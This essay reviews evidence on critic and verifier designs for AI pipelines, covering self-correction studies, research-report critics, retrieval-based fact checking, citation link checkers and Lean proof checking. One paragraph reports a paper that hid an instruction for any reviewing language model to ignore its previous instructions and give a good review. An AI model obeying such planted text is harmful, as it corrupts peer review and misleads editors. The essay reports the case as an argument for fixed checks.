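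Refusing to answer can raise accuracy on the remaining questions without making a system any better at mathematics, but it can't raise the overall score, because an unanswered problem scores zero. According to Luong and Mirrokni's graph, Aletheia scored about 46% overall on the PhD-level exercises, while Deep Think, its underlying model, scored about 38% at its best. On the olympiad problems, Deep Think alone reached about 90%.

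These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the design than any for the other two systems. Both sides used the same base model, so a stronger second model can't explain the difference. Extra computation is also an unlikely explanation. Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think at many levels of computation, and Aletheia did better than runs that used as much or more, although they couldn't precisely control how much Aletheia used.

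Aletheia differs from Deep Think in its prompts, restarts, reviser and verifier, so it is uncertain which part of the design helps. Replacing only the verifier's verdicts with random ones would show how much the verdicts matter. The lead on the olympiad set is also small, at five points, or about one and a half problems.

Feng and colleagues cite a similar 2025 system by Huang and Yang, whose solver-and-verifier loop raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on that year's olympiad, so the benefit isn't limited to Google's model. But olympiad proofs are short and use only standard theorems, so Aletheia's verifier faced a harder test on 700 open problems from a list of Paul Erdős's conjectures. Human experts graded the answers it accepted.

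### Critique, and what a 13.9% gain means

Microsoft released Critique in March 2026 as part of Researcher, the tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches for sources and writes long reports. An OpenAI GPT model writes the report and Anthropic's Claude then reviews it, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. This arrangement is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models.

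*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, says that the second model judges the report against a rubric, or fixed list of criteria. It checks whether the sources are reputable and suitable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. It then writes an improved report itself, so it acts as an editor as well as a critic. The citation check addresses a common fault. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two such research tools had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search.

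The evidence for Critique comes from DRACO, which consists of 100 research tasks adapted from requests to Perplexity, a company that sells a competing tool. The tasks cover ten fields, including medicine, law and finance. Each has about 39 criteria on average. Roughly half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth, presentation and citations. A judge model decides whether the report meets each criterion. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as a false or dangerous statement, and the score is

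score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with negative totals counted as zero. A report that earns 70 of 100 available points but also commits a fault with a weight of −10 scores 60%.

The choice of judge changes the scores a great deal, as these results from *DRACO* show.

| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
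|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 67.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 31.7% | 52.1% | 49.4% |

Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest judge. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more than the best system in the table, a competitor's product that scored 50.4. Microsoft reports this as a 13.88% gain, but that percentage is a lead relative to the competitor's score and doesn't measure the effect of adding a critic.

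The same post does compare Critique with Researcher running on a single model. Adding Critique raised scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. These gains and a smaller one for citations are all statistically significant. If the gains are measured on the same scale of 0 to 100 as the 7-point lead over Perplexity, as they seem to be, the second model accounts for less than half of that lead, and Researcher was already ahead without it.

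Even the smaller gain can't be credited to criticism itself, because the second model adds computation and, coming from a different company, may be better at some of the work. In the table, changing the model from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the score of Perplexity's system under the same judge by 7.1 points, as much as Critique's entire lead. To separate these effects, Microsoft would need to have GPT review its own draft with the same rubric, and have Claude write reports alone with the same total computation. The comparisons reported by gauravanand include neither test.

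The result also calls for caution because the rubric instructs the second model to look for completeness and precise citations, and DRACO awards points for both. That is a reasonable way to build a product, and some of the improvement is surely real. But factual accuracy, the property most relevant to unsupported claims, improved less than presentation.

### What critique does to a set of ideas

A critic can also change which ideas a system proposes. It might stop the generator from repeating similar ideas, or it might push every hypothesis towards what the critic most readily accepts. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much difference the critic makes. The system it tested proposes explanations for unexpected experimental findings, each a causal chain from a first molecular event to the observed result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts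 as both generator and critic, so no stronger second model is involved.

The researchers fixed five opening hypotheses for each of four findings from unpublished company data. They ran the rest of the process five times each with no critique, one round of critique and up to five rounds. A separate judge model compared the final hypotheses in pairs to check whether the two described the same mechanism.

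Of the critic's 332 separate demands, the generator conceded 61%, answered 27% with reasons, partly met 9% and ignored the rest. Repeated runs without critique always ended with the same mechanisms, but with one round of critique, 58% to 76% of pairs of runs from identical starting points ended with different mechanisms, depending on the finding.

That variation makes the effect of critique harder to measure, because runs with and without critique would differ somewhat anyway. Byun and colleagues therefore subtracted the average difference between runs at the same setting. For the first of the four findings, about 64% of pairs differed when one run had no critique and the other had one round, compared with an average of 29% for runs at the same setting, an extra difference of about 35 points. Across all four findings, the first round of critique added 34.5 points, and going from one round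 to five added only 1.3, which could easily be chance.

A pipeline builder could conclude that most of the change comes from the first round and that later rounds may not be worth running. Because nobody knows the true mechanisms, it is unclear whether the change is an improvement. If the critic were steering hypotheses towards one correct explanation, repeated runs should tend to agree, so it is a little worrying that they differed. Several explanations may be equally plausible, but a generator that accepts most objections will also accept some bad ones.

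The scatter doesn't show that critique makes ideas more diverse either. It compares one run with another, whereas a scientist usually wants to know how many distinct ideas a single run produces. Byun and colleagues didn't measure whether critique raises or lowers that number, and their other experiments show why it would be hard to measure. They edited hypotheses to change the first event in the causal chain, which by their definition changes the mechanism. The judge model classified 83% of the pairs of original and edited hypotheses as different. A method based on shared words detected none of the differences, and one based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, detected 8%.

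The judge's instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of method. The judge model called 38% of the edited pairs different when given no definition of "same mechanism", and 96% when given a step-by-step definition. A critic could therefore appear to widen or narrow the range of ideas depending on how the researcher counts them. Pipelines that use embeddings to remove duplicate hypotheses before a scientist sees them may likewise delete an idea with a different cause because the rest of its wording is similar.

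## The case that outside evidence does the work

Co-Scientist's critic became much better at spotting already published ideas once it could search for them. People who credit outside evidence with a pipeline's gains expect this pattern to be typical. A critic that sees only the draft, especially one running on the same model, has little information that the generator lacked, so it has little basis for telling a right answer from a wrong one. According to this view, a pipeline improves when it receives information from outside, such as a document, a test result or a person's correction.

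The simplest test is to have a model review its own answer with nothing new to go on, which researchers call self-correction.

### Reviewing an answer with no new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again given the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

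| | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key is outside information, and it can produce most of a gain without any reviewing. The common-sense questions each have five options. Suppose a program replaced each GPT-3.5 answer that the key marked wrong with a random pick from the remaining options. Within two tries, it would fix half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

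Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge their own reasoning. They also suggest that asking for a review pushes the model off its first answer, particularly when the wrong options sound relevant. That effect probably explains much of the fall from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's smaller losses are less certain because the researchers tested it on only 200 questions per set, so a two-point loss is four questions.

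Two more of their experiments show how a review can appear to help. In one, three copies of a model debated their answers to school mathematics problems and got 83.0% right after nine responses in total. The most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. In the other, a constrained writing task, self-correction with the prompts from an earlier study raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but that study's review instructions included information about the task that its original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved this information into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1.

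Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction worked in three situations: when reliable feedback came from outside the model, when developers had trained the model on a large number of corrections, and when the task was unusually suitable, for instance because the answer split into parts that the model could check separately. Training has become more important since then because developers now routinely train models to question their own reasoning.

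### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error alone may not know better, or it may know and fail to use the knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by planting an identical mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The model then continued, and Tsui recorded how often it reached the right final answer. The measure is

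blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, it averaged 64.5%. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would score about 65%. The average measures the relative gap between these two conditions, on errors that Tsui planted, and not the share of their own errors that models leave uncorrected.

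Part of this result counts against the outside-evidence view. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the gap by 89.3%, though the word contains no information about the question. The models evidently had the knowledge, and either a prompt or a change of speaker was enough to get them to use it. This supports the argument for giving a critic the draft in a fresh context.

But many planted mistakes are ones the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors. Attributing the errors to someone else wasn't enough to get most of them caught, though it isn't clear how many of the missed errors were beyond the models' knowledge.

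Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which usually show polished answers and almost never show a writer noticing a mistake. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its gap by 76%. Models already trained to reason at length had little or no gap.

### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, and they often stop partway to check it. If earlier failures of self-correction came from a lack of such training, self-correction should now work much better, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

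*First Try Matters* (2025) tracked what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first candidate answer. More than 90% of their later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of this is unavoidable, since a right answer needs no correction, but the models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

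These results may be compatible with Tsui's. A reasoning model may correct many mistakes before it reaches a first answer, and the errors that remain are presumably the ones it is least able to detect.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 29 open models, some of them reasoning models, a second pass at their answers. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Whether it helps depends on three quantities. With *a* for the share of first answers that are right, *r* for the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *h* for the share of right answers that it spoils,

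change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But because 89% of its first answers were right, it spoiled 159 answers and repaired 122. At those rates, revision improves accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of first answers are right. A high base rate of right answers works against revision, just as it works against flag precision. As generators improve, a review must spoil a smaller share of right answers to be worth running.

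Among the reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on school mathematics, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216. About half of the Phi model's first attempts had reached the limit on working length, so its result doesn't show how it would score with two complete attempts.

The most favourable evidence for self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check by substituting the values. Reviewing their own answers raised accuracy from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. On the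 multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected 10.6% of the answers but spoiled 9.3%.

So the 2023 result no longer holds as a general rule. Current models can gain from reviewing their own work, though Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same computation for fresh attempts would have helped as much. The large gains also came on questions that contained everything needed for a conclusive check, which a question about a birthday or a drug dose does not. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that models improved both with and without external sources, but more steadily with them. The outside-evidence view still holds in a narrower form, which is that a review needs something firm to check against, usually a document when the claim is factual.

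### Writing questions from a draft

RARR, the retrieve-and-revise system mentioned earlier, brings in documents after the draft is finished. It uses PaLM, a Google model from 2022, for every step except searching for passages and ranking them.

Suppose the draft says that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The system writes questions covering each point in the draft, including "How often does your nostrils switch?" It runs this step three times and pools the questions so that it misses fewer points. It then sends each question to Google, takes five web pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the passage that best fits the question. Here the passage cites a 2016 study in which the average was about two hours.

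Next comes an agreement test. The model writes the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, then checks whether they match. If they don't, an editor finds the words responsible and changes them, in this case from "45 minutes" to "2 hours". Software rejects any edit that changes too much of the text. The system then moves to the next question.

Wrong passages are the obvious weakness, and the agreement test is partly meant to limit the errors they cause. When the researchers removed the test, the system edited the draft to match every passage it found. For example, one draft said that ocean currents had carried a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The system found a passage that said ships' ballast water often spreads invasive species but didn't mention the starfish, and the editor changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

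The test doesn't catch every such case. One draft correctly said that a police drama had aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel showing repeats, and the system changed NBC to MeTV. The page was accurate, but it was about the repeats rather than the original broadcast.

Outdated sources are harder to guard against, but the wording of the search helps, because searching for a claim tends to turn up pages that repeat it. One draft included the sentence "California produces the most peaches." Searching for that sentence turned up an article with the same claim. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" turned up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

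Human judges checked how many sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported. RARR's edits raised the share from 35% to 43% for PaLM's answers to factual questions, and from 13% to 28% for its answers in a dialogue. More than half the sentences still lacked full support, partly because RARR usually keeps a claim when it finds no evidence about it. Accuracy also rose by roughly 5% on the factual questions, but fell slightly on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. In one answer, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

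Kamoi and colleagues classify this kind of experiment as unfair to the first draft, because the generator wrote from memory while the reviser could search. A generator with the same search results might have got the facts right at once. The objection is sound, but it concerns when the evidence should arrive and is consistent with the idea that evidence is what helps. If anything, it suggests that a pipeline could do without the reviser.

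### Claims less than a day old

Some claims are too recent for any model to have learned about in training. Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* describes RealTiCheck, a tool that computer scientists at the University of California San Diego built for such claims and presented in November 2026. It searches only the last 24 hours of coverage from news organisations the user has chosen.

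For each claim, a language model writes five questions that challenge it. The tool retrieves the top ten results for each question, breaks them into pieces and searches each piece for evidence about the claim. A final machine-learning step combines the findings to judge whether the sources support the claim. The researchers found that challenging questions worked better than a less adversarial approach. That fits the peach example, since a challenging question is less likely to return pages that merely repeat the claim.

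The team ran the tool on 174 claims, all less than a day old, that fact-checkers had selected from mainstream news sites. Seven professional fact-checkers then reviewed the tool's verdicts and agreed with 87% of them. Homeland Security News Wire doesn't report how many of the claims were unsupported. If most were supported, a tool that approved everything would also agree with the fact-checkers most of the time, so we can't tell from the 87% how often the tool catches unsupported claims. Seeing the tool's verdicts first may also have influenced the fact-checkers.

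Even so, outside evidence is hardest to replace for this kind of claim. A model's memory contains nothing about yesterday's events, and rereading the claim can only show whether it is plausible. The source restriction lowers the risk of relying on an unreliable page, but the user has to choose which sources are reliable. The search is also more likely to find nothing, and "unsupported" may then mean only that the chosen outlets haven't covered the story yet. Deepak Kumar, who led the work, says the tool doesn't determine whether claims are true.

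### Changing only the retrieval

Measuring how much retrieval matters to a checker requires holding everything else fixed. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, using 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages. The researchers tested four retrieval methods on the same answers and lists of claims.

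The first method searched whole guideline records, such as a complete table. The second searched smaller pieces, such as one recommendation or one row. The third searched only the pieces from the right guideline, and the fourth only those from the right section of it. The researchers repeated the experiment three times and audited all 606 rejections by hand. A physician confirmed 59 distinct errors.

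| What the verifier searched | Errors caught, of 59 | Flag precision | Runs ending with no claim rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 42 | 44.7% | 86.0% |
| Smaller pieces | 42 | 46.8% | 89.5% |
| Smaller pieces, right guideline | 43 | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Smaller pieces, right guideline and section | 47 | 50.6% | 95.1% |

Better retrieval helped modestly. The best method caught five more errors than the worst, but about half its flags were still false. It also relied on a label showing which section each question came from. In practice, a doctor would have to supply that label or the software would have to guess it. All four methods gave the verifier passages, so the comparison shows how much the choice of passages matters but not how much worse a verifier would do without any.

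The counts in the table pool the three repetitions, and the 59 errors include only those that at least one method had flagged. The physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the verdicts, to estimate how many errors all four methods missed. The result implies that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or some 450 of 14,274, compared with 284 real errors among the rejected claims. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 95 to 960 missed errors, but the verifier may well have missed more errors than it caught.

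Correction depended on the verifier too. When it rejected a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. The table's last column shows how often the verifier had stopped rejecting claims by the end, but an answer could pass and still be wrong. Masimov and colleagues don't report how accurate the corrections were for each method. Across all four methods, 38 of the 59 errors were fully corrected and eight were changed to a weaker, more defensible form. But of the 49 real errors still flagged in final answers, the rewriting had introduced 17. In 15 of the distinct claims the researchers traced, the verifier rejected a correct statement and the rewrite made it wrong.

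Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, a roughly tenfold reduction. That compares 284 erroneous claims at the start with 32 erroneous answers at the end. Counting claims both times, errors fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Neither figure includes errors that the verifier accepted. If there were 450 of those, that would be nearly one for every four answers.

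In the audit, 87 of the 606 rejections were false alarms caused by gaps or differences between sources. Of these, 37 concerned claims that followed a different edition of the guideline, and 50 concerned claims that another medical source supported and the guideline records didn't contradict. The verifier misjudged another 235 claims, almost three times as many, rejecting them even though they agreed with the guideline.

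### When the search fails

That proportion comes from a small collection, with at most 1,035 passages to search and every table checked by hand by the researchers. Finding the evidence becomes a much bigger problem in larger collections.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared verdicts based on retrieved passages with verdicts based on passages chosen by human annotators. The annotators' passages raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. For claims about climate change from social media, the first five results of a standard keyword search of 394,000 scientific abstracts included only about 6% of the relevant ones. Two Llama 3.1 models judged these claims less accurately with the retrieved abstracts than with the claim alone. A stronger model than these, which date from 2024, might be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but it couldn't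 use evidence that the search had missed.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system on 293 claims, using a small open model. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system searched the full sources, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages, instead of small collections built from the annotators' own evidence. They tried several ways of letting the model decide what was missing and search again, but none recovered the lost accuracy. In the small collections, the repeated searches took two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

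The small collections also show that a system can still fail after it retrieves the right evidence. One search found all the necessary passages for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and in 33 of those cases the verifier had the complete evidence. The verifier gave no definite verdict in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave one, but a fixed software rule overrode it.

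One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but the model entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule required at least one supporting passage for that verdict, and there was none, so the verdict was changed to "not enough information". The rule had caught a real contradiction, but the final answer was still wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues found that rules like this lowered accuracy by six points on one of the three sets of claims.

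## The case for fixed rules and formal proof

People who favour fixed rules propose that software should settle every question that has an exact answer, and models should handle only the rest. Software can check whether a web address leads to a page or whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document, and it can do so identically every time. Using a model for these checks adds a chance of error. Supporters would say that the rule that changed the Labor Day verdict is not an argument against rules in general, because it decided what to do when a model's reasoning and its verdict disagree, which needs judgement.

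Fixed checks are also harder to manipulate. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on a paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was for any language model reviewing the paper to ignore its previous instructions and write a good review. A program that only looks up the paper's references can't follow such an instruction, though a model critic might.

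The proposal divides the work roughly as follows.

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | A lookup of its address or identifier |
| Has the document changed since the system fetched it? | A comparison of digital fingerprints |
| Is the source recent enough, and has anyone retracted it? | A rule that someone set in advance |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A model that people have tested on labelled examples |
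| What should a reader make of conflicting evidence? | A specialist, perhaps with a model's help |
| Is the claim safe to act on in medicine, law or finance? | A person with the full record of checks |

Software runs first, so the model only has to decide whether a particular passage supports a particular claim. The part of a check that software handles exactly can be very small. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a document, but it can't tell whether the next sentence retracts the quoted statement. It will also reject a genuine quotation if its apostrophes are in a different style, unless the programmer has allowed for that.

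### Cited addresses that never existed

The simplest exact check on a citation is whether its source exists. Rao and colleagues used software to request each web address that a model cited. If the request failed, the software searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the address had once worked. If there was no copy, the address had probably never existed, and they counted it as invented. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these addresses may have been real.

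In a test of ten models and research tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, between 5% and 18% of the cited web addresses were dead, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. Google's research tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented addresses. OpenAI's research tool had a fairly high share of dead addresses, 10.1% of those it cited, but only 3.5% of those it cited appeared to be invented, so most of its dead links were to real pages that had gone offline. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, every dead address appeared to be invented. A pipeline can often replace a dead link to a real page with an archived copy, but an invented address has no page to recover, and the claim citing it may have no source.

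Published papers also cite invented sources. According to Retraction Watch, an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University found that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz's group used AI to distinguish invented references from real ones that had, for example, an abbreviated title. An exact check of whether a source exists is therefore possible only when the reference includes an identifier that software can look up.

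Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, an 83-line Python link checker that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so that each could check its own citations and replace bad ones. In the table, "broken" covers dead and invented addresses.

| | Broken without the tool | Broken with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
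|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

These are large improvements for such a small program. The exact figures are a little uncertain, because the paper also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. That is hard to reconcile with the table's 0.6%, unless the higher figure includes addresses the model proposed and then dropped.

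The experiment measured only whether pages exist. A model that replaced an invented URL with a working link to an irrelevant page would have improved its score without helping the reader.

The tool also depended on the model to act on its results. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained. An advocate of fixed rules would recommend having software delete them, although the claims would then have no citation.

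### When software can't tell

Most unknown addresses are cases where a site blocks automated visitors, requires payment or takes too long to respond. A pipeline with only two verdicts must either accept or reject them all, and either choice causes errors. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 unknown addresses in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. If the same share holds for Claude's unknown addresses, rejecting them all would wrongly remove about 18% of its citations. Accepting them all would let through dead links in about 2.2% of its citations, more than the 0.8% that the tool had left.

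The argument for a third verdict, "unresolved", is that missing evidence would then never count as approval. The system would return "unresolved" when it lacked the information or the authority to decide. "Verified" would mean that the claim had passed every required check, and "rejected" that it had failed at least one.

A reviewer would still have to open the unresolved addresses, nearly four of the roughly 18 that Claude cited per answer. That is much less work than opening all 18, but a service that answers thousands of questions a day would probably have to release many answers with those citations labelled as unresolved.

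### Few false alarms and many misses

In July 2026 the developer of a rule-based citation checker published a small simulation of its performance. The checker starts each citation at 100 points, subtracts points for an old source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories, and rejects any citation whose score falls too low. The simulation drew about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. The checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so its flag precision was 100% and its detection rate was 37%. Many of the 33 it missed were invented health claims with none of the obvious signs.

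Most rule-based checkers probably have a similar profile, with few false alarms and many missed errors. Each rule covers a fault that its author foresaw, and a careful author chooses signs of it that almost never occur in good sources. A citation that breaks no rule passes even if it is wrong. The detection rate can't exceed the share of errors that show a listed sign, and a fluent model's errors often show none.

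A low false-rejection rate matters a lot when errors are rare. In the formula for flag precision given earlier, a false-rejection rate of zero makes precision 100%, whatever the share of wrong claims. Unlike a model-based checker's flags, a good rule's flags stay reliable as drafts improve, so software can act on them without a person checking first.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 100 wrong, rules that catch 37% of wrong claims would release 963 claims, of which 63 (6.5%) would be wrong. With the model-based checker, only 2.4% of the released claims were wrong, but it also rejected 90 correct claims.

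The simulation is weak evidence for either the false-rejection rate or the detection rate. It included only 48 genuine citations, so it could easily have produced no false alarms even if the checker's underlying false-rejection rate were several per cent. The developer also wrote the fabricated citations by hand and aimed the keyword rules at conspicuous misinformation, which may have inflated the detection rate. But the checker estimated reliability from outward signs, which is closer to judgement than to an exact check. It never looked up whether a source existed, and a lookup might have caught many of the fabricated citations it missed.

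### What Lean confirms

A formal proof checker accepts a claim only if it comes with a complete proof, whereas citation rules accept any claim that doesn't break them.

Lean, the most widely used system in recent AI mathematics, is both a programming language and a proof checker. A person or model writes a theorem and its proof as code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the two layers that process this code. A large outer layer expands shortcuts and translates the code into a minimal language. A small program called the kernel then checks, step by step, that the conclusion follows from a few axioms and from results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or how many attempts failed first, as with the factors of 8,051.

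Formal checking can verify a proof too long for anyone to read, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and released it in November 2026 as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Xataka reports that every version accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes.

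The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one its author meant. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance establishes only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. Suppose someone translates Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to require that the second number be prime. The statement is now trivial, since every such number is 2 plus something else. Lean would accept a valid proof of a line or two that establishes nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. An assumption that nothing can satisfy is worse, because any conclusion follows from it.

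Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has proposed asking four questions about any proof described as verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, and a tool called Comparator checks whether the code proves the intended statement. Judging whether the statement is right requires someone who understands the mathematics, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes this as the part of the job that has to remain human.

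The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It fits on one line, and Alpöge didn't write it because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A new theorem about objects that its author has just defined is much harder to check, because an error in any of the definitions can change what the theorem means.

### From a draft proof to Lean

In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine Lean with a critic that reads ordinary prose. Their system has two parts, Rethlas and Archon.

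Rethlas writes the proof in ordinary mathematical language, using GPT-5.4 as both generator and verifier. The generator can work through small examples, look for counterexamples, split the problem into smaller goals and search a collection of 13.6 million mathematical statements for useful results. When all its plans fail, it looks for what the failures have in common and makes new plans. The verifier then reads the proof in order, looking for skipped steps. It checks that each cited theorem exists, applies to the problem and uses its terms in the same sense as the proof. It also checks whether any unused assumption is really unnecessary, since it can be a sign of a missing argument. If the verifier finds a fault, the generator revises the proof.

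A proof that passes goes to Archon, which translates it into Lean. Archon splits the work into smaller tasks and uses the errors that Lean reports to identify what to fix.

The researchers tried the system on an algebra question that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. Rethlas produced a proof using an older theorem from its search, and Archon formalised it with essentially no human involvement. Although the prose proof had passed Rethlas's verifier, Archon had to fill substantial gaps in it and in the papers it cited. Mathematicians routinely leave out details that a specialist can supply, so a gap isn't necessarily an error, but only the formal stage established that these gaps could be filled. The paper describes a few successes, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't measure its success rate.

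### Statements that compile but mean something else

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, tested how often their system mistranslates theorems into Lean, using 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Nearly all the statements compiled, but only 57% to 62% meant the same as the original, depending on the underlying model. In a separate test, the system proved about 83% of 248 theorems that people had already stated in Lean, with one attempt at each. The two sets of problems differ, but stating a theorem faithfully may now be harder for such systems than proving it. Stronger models than the two used, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, may do better.

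Turing Agent tries to catch these errors before work on the proof begins. A language-model agent compares the Lean statement with the original text, which Lean can't do itself. The agent checks that both cover the same objects, make the same assumptions, put "for every" and "there is" in the same order, and reach the same conclusion. A pipeline built on formal proof therefore still relies on a model's judgement, and if the model misses a mismatch, Lean will check the wrong theorem.

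Once the main statement is fixed, Lean can check much of the planning. When an agent splits a theorem into smaller claims, it must prove in Lean that together they imply the theorem before other agents start proving them. A misunderstood smaller claim can waste a lot of work, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid proof of the main statement.

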